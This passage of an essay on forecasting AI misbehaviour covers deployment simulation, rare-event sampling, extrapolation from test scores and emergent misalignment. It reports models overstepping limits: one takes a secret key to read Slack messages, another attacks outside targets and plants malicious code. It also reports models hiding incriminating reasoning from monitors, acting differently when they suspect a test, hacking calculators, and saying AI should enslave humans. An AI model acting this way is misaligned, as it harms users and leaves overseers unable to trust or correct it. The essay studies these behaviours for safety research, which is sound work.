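The record of the original task helps most when the new model acts much like the old one, because the simulator can then reuse the real responses. It also lets the simulator reproduce unexpected failures, such as a lost connection, which often lead to misbehaviour. In the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply adds that errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can make a model suspect it is in a test. Models apparently suspect this in real use as well.

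A simulation can fool a judge and still give an inaccurate forecast, because the judge may overlook a detail that affects the agent's behaviour. A better test is to run the old model with simulated tools and compare how often it misbehaves with how often it actually did. OpenAI reports that the two sets of rates for GPT-5.4 agreed to just about within the margin of error.

OpenAI has since used the method on new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, mostly in minor ways such as treating existing work as its own. Serious misbehaviour occurred in about 0.01 per cent of simulated tasks for both models. OpenAI counts an action as serious if a reasonable user wouldn't expect it and would strongly object, as when an agent deletes stored data without asking.

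OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 of the company's own coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged run, a user had asked Astra to find out why he was getting duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys, although fewer of its runs were flagged overall.

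The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge took it for the real run in 42.6 per cent of cases. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, but Astra may have had suspicions it didn't write down.

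### Using public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so an outsider can't repeat the main study. Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations would work instead. They replayed 100,000 conversations with each of three models, taking them from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

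Forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

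These are respectable results for conversations that were two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting. They found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the rate seen in real use. But the forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the others. WildChat contains hardly any such tasks, so it is a poor basis for forecasts about agents.

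Sheahan and Carroll also used it to compare 15 models from four developers. They had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in the models' answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also appear in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

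Results from brief everyday chats and elaborate invented scenarios agree surprisingly closely, perhaps because both detect a general tendency to misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a less encouraging explanation, which is that Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, rather than on the rare and dangerous behaviour it is meant to find. If so, the agreement is weak evidence of how well either method would predict dangerous behaviour.

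### Who checks the forecasts

OpenAI trained and sells the models in the main study. It also chose the behaviours, wrote the grading instructions, made the forecasts and counted the real cases. Registering the forecasts in advance limits how far the researchers could adjust them to fit the outcome, but it doesn't let anyone else check the outcome. For example, the miscopied rate of 74 favoured the simulation, and nobody without access to the private data could have discovered the mistake. The researchers found it themselves and published the less favourable result.

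The grader is also an OpenAI model. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may be "marking its own homework" when it compares OpenAI's models with those of other companies. They got almost the same ranking with a different grader, but that was an OpenAI model too. In the main study, the same grader assessed both the simulated and the real answers, so a forecast can look more accurate than it is. If the grader overlooks half of all harassment, the predicted and measured rates may match perfectly while both are half the true rate.

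For many kinds of dishonesty, the grader depends on the model's written reasoning, because an honest mistake and a lie can look the same in the final answer. This evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. The AI publication Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a main contributor to the deployment simulation study, as "deeply worried" by the trend. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the safety report, argues that less frequent but better hidden misbehavior is exactly the combination to fear.

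The halving of serious flags in the coding tasks could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less, that it leaves less evidence, or both. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so a real drop in misbehaviour is easier to believe for deleted data than for subtle deception. A forecaster could learn more by having the monitor judge both models from their actions alone. If Astra's lead over Sol then shrank a lot, part of the original lead probably came from what the models wrote in their reasoning.

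Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056 per cent of the model's answers would break its rules on harassment, not counting other safeguards that might block them. It warned that such estimates sometimes have "significant biases", because replaying conversations with GPT-5.4 hadn't reproduced that model's real rates.

Outside organisations have also tested Astra, though in situations they designed themselves. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 per cent of runs at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

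The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which every tool was simulated and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. For example, it tried to insert malicious code into other people's open-source software. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its choices. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the 12 per cent rate would be a poor forecast of what it would do on a real network.

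## Forecasting actions that have not been seen before

Astra attacked targets outside its exercises often enough for the AI Security Institute to count the attacks. Forecasters also have to consider actions that haven't appeared in any test. Suppose an AI agent that manages files has never deleted a user's data during testing. It might do so only once in ten million tasks, and the developer ran too few to see it, or only when it works alongside other agents, which nobody tested. The danger may also be something else that nobody was looking for.

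A developer can find the rare deletion by sampling more runs or by choosing them more cleverly. Someone has to think of running the agent with other agents to find the deletion that depends on them. More runs won't help with the unlisted action unless someone looks at the results without a fixed list of what to look for.

### What a million clean runs can rule out

If an agent fails once in ten million runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a million runs is

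$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

So the developer has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If users then run the agent a billion times, they will see about 100.

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the agent fails at a rate of p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once p is more than about 3/n. After a million clean runs, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails fewer than 3 times in a million, which could still mean almost 3,000 failures in a billion runs. To lower the limit to one in ten million, she would need 30 million clean runs.

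The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Many safety tests take only one answer to each question, so they miss rare failures even on questions the testers thought of. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1 to 27 per cent.

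Replaying real conversations runs into the same limit, so Williams and colleagues leave the rarest dangers to stress tests, which can't give a rate.

### Sampling risky answers more often

A forecaster can get more failures to study by altering the model so that it fails more often, and then correcting for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. She draws k answers from the altered model and gives each harmful one a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

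$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the altered model's, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives it once in five. In 1,000 tries, the altered model gives it about 200 times. Each of those counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.0005, of a harmful answer, so the total is 0.1 in 1,000 tries, which is the original model's rate of one in 10,000. In 1,000 tries, the original model would probably not have given the harmful answer at all.

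The method can go badly wrong if the altered model produces one kind of failure less often than the original does. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, making its true failure rate 2 in 10,000, but the altered model gives that answer only once in 100,000. The estimates from experiments of 1,000 tries are right on average, but the forecaster will run only one experiment. In 99 out of 100 experiments, the second answer never appears, and her estimate is about half the true rate. In the other, it appears with a weight of 10, and her estimate is about 50 times too high.

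Angell and colleagues alter a model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations that makes it less likely to refuse. A stronger pattern produces more failures but makes the altered model less like the original, so they choose the strength carefully. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

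Long answers make the weights unstable. If the altered model makes each word 5 per cent more likely than the original does, the difference compounds to a factor of about 130 over 100 words. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain the model to fail more often while monitoring how evenly the weights are spread. When a few answers begin to dominate, they keep the retrained model closer to the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the simplest events with probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. But the models, GPT-2 and a version of Gemma 2, were small, and the simplest events concerned whether particular words appeared,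 which is much easier to check than whether an agent has done harm.

Another approach breaks a rare event into steps without changing the model. If a one-in-a-million failure requires six steps, and one in ten of the runs that start each step completes it, the forecaster can estimate each of those fractions from a modest number of runs and multiply them. After each step, she drops the runs that did not complete it and copies the rest. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a similar method on half-written answers, concentrating on those that seem most likely to end in the failure.

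If the search finds no failures, the estimated failure rate may be zero, which is dangerous when the real rate is tiny but not zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared estimators on small models and found that the best one depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were penalized. Their own method did better in most comparisons when both were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the older method.

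All these methods are still simulations, although importance sampling runs a deliberately altered model and then reweights the results to correct for the change. They also require the forecaster to define the failure in advance, so a search for deleted files won't reveal other kinds of failure.

### Extrapolating from the closest calls

A forecaster can also estimate the worst failure in a large deployment by studying how close the model came to failing in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. That probability can be one in 10,000 even if the model has never misbehaved on the prompt.

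They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores. On this scale, the fraction of prompts that score above a given value tends to fall along a straight line when plotted as a logarithm. If the line has slope a and intercept b, the score that one prompt in n exceeds is

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The slope is negative, so the score rises with n. Converting the score back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

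Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth riskiest has a one in 100 million chance. The tenth riskiest is a one-in-100 prompt and the riskiest is a one-in-1,000 prompt, so a tenfold increase in rarity halves the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If this pattern continues, the number of zeros for the riskiest prompt halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

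| One prompt in | Chance of a harmful answer | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | −0.14 | forecast |

The model looks safe in a test of 1,000 prompts, but a deployment with a million prompts should include one that the model answers harmfully about a third of the time.

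Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on requests for help with making 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, but were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method.

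Many of these probabilities were tiny, and an error of a factor of 50 may not matter to anyone when it is the difference between one in a billion and one in 50 billion. The forecasts were more useful when the behaviour was less rare. In another experiment, the researchers varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer would want forecasts for the questions where the model had never favoured the bad choice during the test. On those, the forecasts were off by 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

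None of these forecasts went beyond about a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but this is hard to check.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real chatbot users' messages that a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

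The most likely reason is that some kinds of prompt are both rare and unusually risky. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most of the prompts are moderately clever attempts to extract it, but about one in 300 is an attack that a computer has optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts will contain none of these attacks 87 per cent of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts will almost certainly contain one. When the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from the ordinary attempts, and fitting a better curve to them wouldn't help. Jones and colleagues had a language model write all the requests for each substance from one instruction, which probably made their prompts more alike than real users' messages.

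Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune it so that its highest scores in a large set of prompts fall on the line drawn from a small set. In the password game, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A version that hardly changed the model reduced the error on the toxic messages by a factor of about three. A model could in principle learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password in a later part of its reply that the score doesn't cover. The researchers checked more than 8,000 longer replies from one of the trained models and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. They haven't tried the method on any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

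### Familiar actions in new settings

Extrapolation assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the password leaks from only the mildest kind of attempt. When they then tested the model on the other kinds, the squared error rose from about 3 to 14.

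A change of wording can be enough to create a new setting. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each harmful request without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million tries, but 19 per cent of the time for the riskiest rewording. A forecaster could have measured the first rate perfectly without being able to predict the second.

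The AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises can also test forecasting. A forecaster who used Astra's rate of attacks under the stricter instructions to predict its rate under the others would have been wrong by a factor of 30, although the model and the kind of task were the same. A forecaster who applied the general rule that models take more liberties when they aren't forbidden to would have predicted the direction of the change, but not its size.

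Testing many settings makes a forecaster more likely to find such differences. *AM-Bench* (2026) places AI agents in scenarios from seven industries, with five kinds of threat to the agent. Misbehaviour was more common than studies of single scenarios had suggested, and varied more between models. Most models misbehaved most reliably when they perceived both a threat and an opportunity to do something about it. Forecasters can use this pattern to choose which new settings to test first.

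Some agents in *AM-Bench* took an opportunity to misbehave without fully understanding it or giving any justification. A forecaster who imagines herself as a scheming agent would probably miss these cases, because she would be looking for a reason to act.

Putting agents together creates another kind of new setting. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) examines groups in which some agents are planted to push the others towards a bad decision. In one scenario, a forecast based on how a single agent behaved alone overestimated the average response of an ordinary group by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then recorded how agents responded to one another without planted agents, and used this to forecast the results with two, four or five planted agents. All three forecasts were within 0.008 of the actual result.

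This is impressive for a situation the forecasters hadn't observed, although they had already seen the group with other numbers of planted agents and had used those results to choose the type of formula. Studying agents individually can work too. In the same scenario, tests of a single agent closely predicted the others' average response when six planted agents acted without arguing.

Simulation is the obvious method when a forecaster can describe the new setting, because she can run the model in it. When she can't describe it, she has to rely on a rule about which differences from past settings matter. Bellot and colleagues proved that past behaviour can't determine what an agent will do after an unspecified change, and their result applies fully to this case.

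### An effect that few researchers expected

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow bad thing could make it behave badly in general, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice, deceived people and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code.

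The models didn't always behave this way, and small changes to the training data greatly changed the results. A commentary on the paper, *on emergent misalignment*, describes several comparisons. Training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested, had no such effect. When the models learned to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, they behaved badly on other tasks only after the same trigger. Training on lists of numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, also produced some of the effect.

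The researchers found this by accident. Betley said they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether a model can describe behaviour it has learned. When asked whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves poorly, so the researchers checked whether this was true. In this case, asking the models about themselves pointed to a problem that no test had been designed to find, though their answers gave little idea of what form it would take.

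Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans says the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the models' praise of Hitler and hostility to humans. He also told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

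The survey was small, by Evans's account, and it asked about surprise rather than probabilities. But it made the researchers' task easier than usual, because they only had to recognise the action on a list, and thinking of an unlisted action is normally the hardest part of predicting it.

After publication, some people on Twitter said the result was obvious. One argued that a model trained to work against its users in one area would naturally do so in others. That may be a sound explanation, but it counts as a forecast only if someone made it before seeing the result. Colin Fraser said he had predicted the effect and was still surprised. He had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. *on emergent misalignment* gives him only a little credit, because so many different results would have fit that prediction.

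A forecaster can use a general rule to predict specific behaviours that nobody has listed, for example by asking what else a malicious character would do. Simulation doesn't require a list either, provided that someone examines the output without deciding in advance what to look for. OpenAI's audit of simulated conversations found calculator hacking this way. To predict emergent misalignment this way, however, the developer would also have had to simulate the training and then ask a coding model about subjects other than code.

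### Did later explanations predict new cases?

Some predictions in *on emergent misalignment* were specific enough to test. One popular explanation was that the training that produced emergent misalignment had simply reversed OpenAI's earlier training of GPT-4o on what to avoid. If so, emergent misalignment should not appear in a base model, which has had no such earlier training. Claude 3.7 gave an 85 per cent chance that it would. Janus, a commentator on language models, expected the effect to be stronger in more capable models of the same general type.

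Both predictions seem to have been right. In a later talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported that the effect appears in models that have not yet been trained on human preferences, and that it is stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. The first result counts against the idea that the effect comes only from reversing OpenAI's earlier training. Two successes are too few to show that anyone had a reliable theory, especially since the commentary contains many other guesses that people may have forgotten.

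*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless or unrelated data. Thinking of the model as a character easily explains the results from bad advice, but the results from harmless data would be harder to explain that way.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how similar each test question was to the training examples in the base model's internal representation. After narrow training, the models behaved worse on questions closer to those examples, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour over 12 combinations of model and data. They reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations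 before narrow training could be used to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

A developer can measure these things before training, so they could support real forecasts. But they only show which questions on a list are likely to bring out bad behaviour. A developer in 2024 with the same measurements and a list of only coding questions would have learned nothing about a model's views on enslaving humans.

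The effect also depends on details that have little to do with good and evil. Evans suggests that it occurs because the training rewards malice in one area and nothing rewards good behaviour elsewhere. If so, a few good examples might cure it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples did seem to erase the misalignment almost at once, but largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A forecaster who considered only what the examples meant would have missed the effect of their length.

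Even a correct forecast of how often a model misbehaves overall could be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares eight models trained on 13 datasets and shows that models with the same rate of misbehavior on a standard set of questions can misbehave in different ways. One might give dangerous advice and another might lie, and these problems would call for different precautions.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests such explanations more fairly by having forecasters predict misalignment from the training data. Ten of its 32 datasets consist of examples of a particular fault, chosen so that an automated safety monitor doesn't flag them. Another 16 mix faults into ordinary training data in varying amounts, which is closer to how a developer might introduce them by accident. The remaining six are harmless, so a forecaster who always predicts misalignment will be wrong about them.
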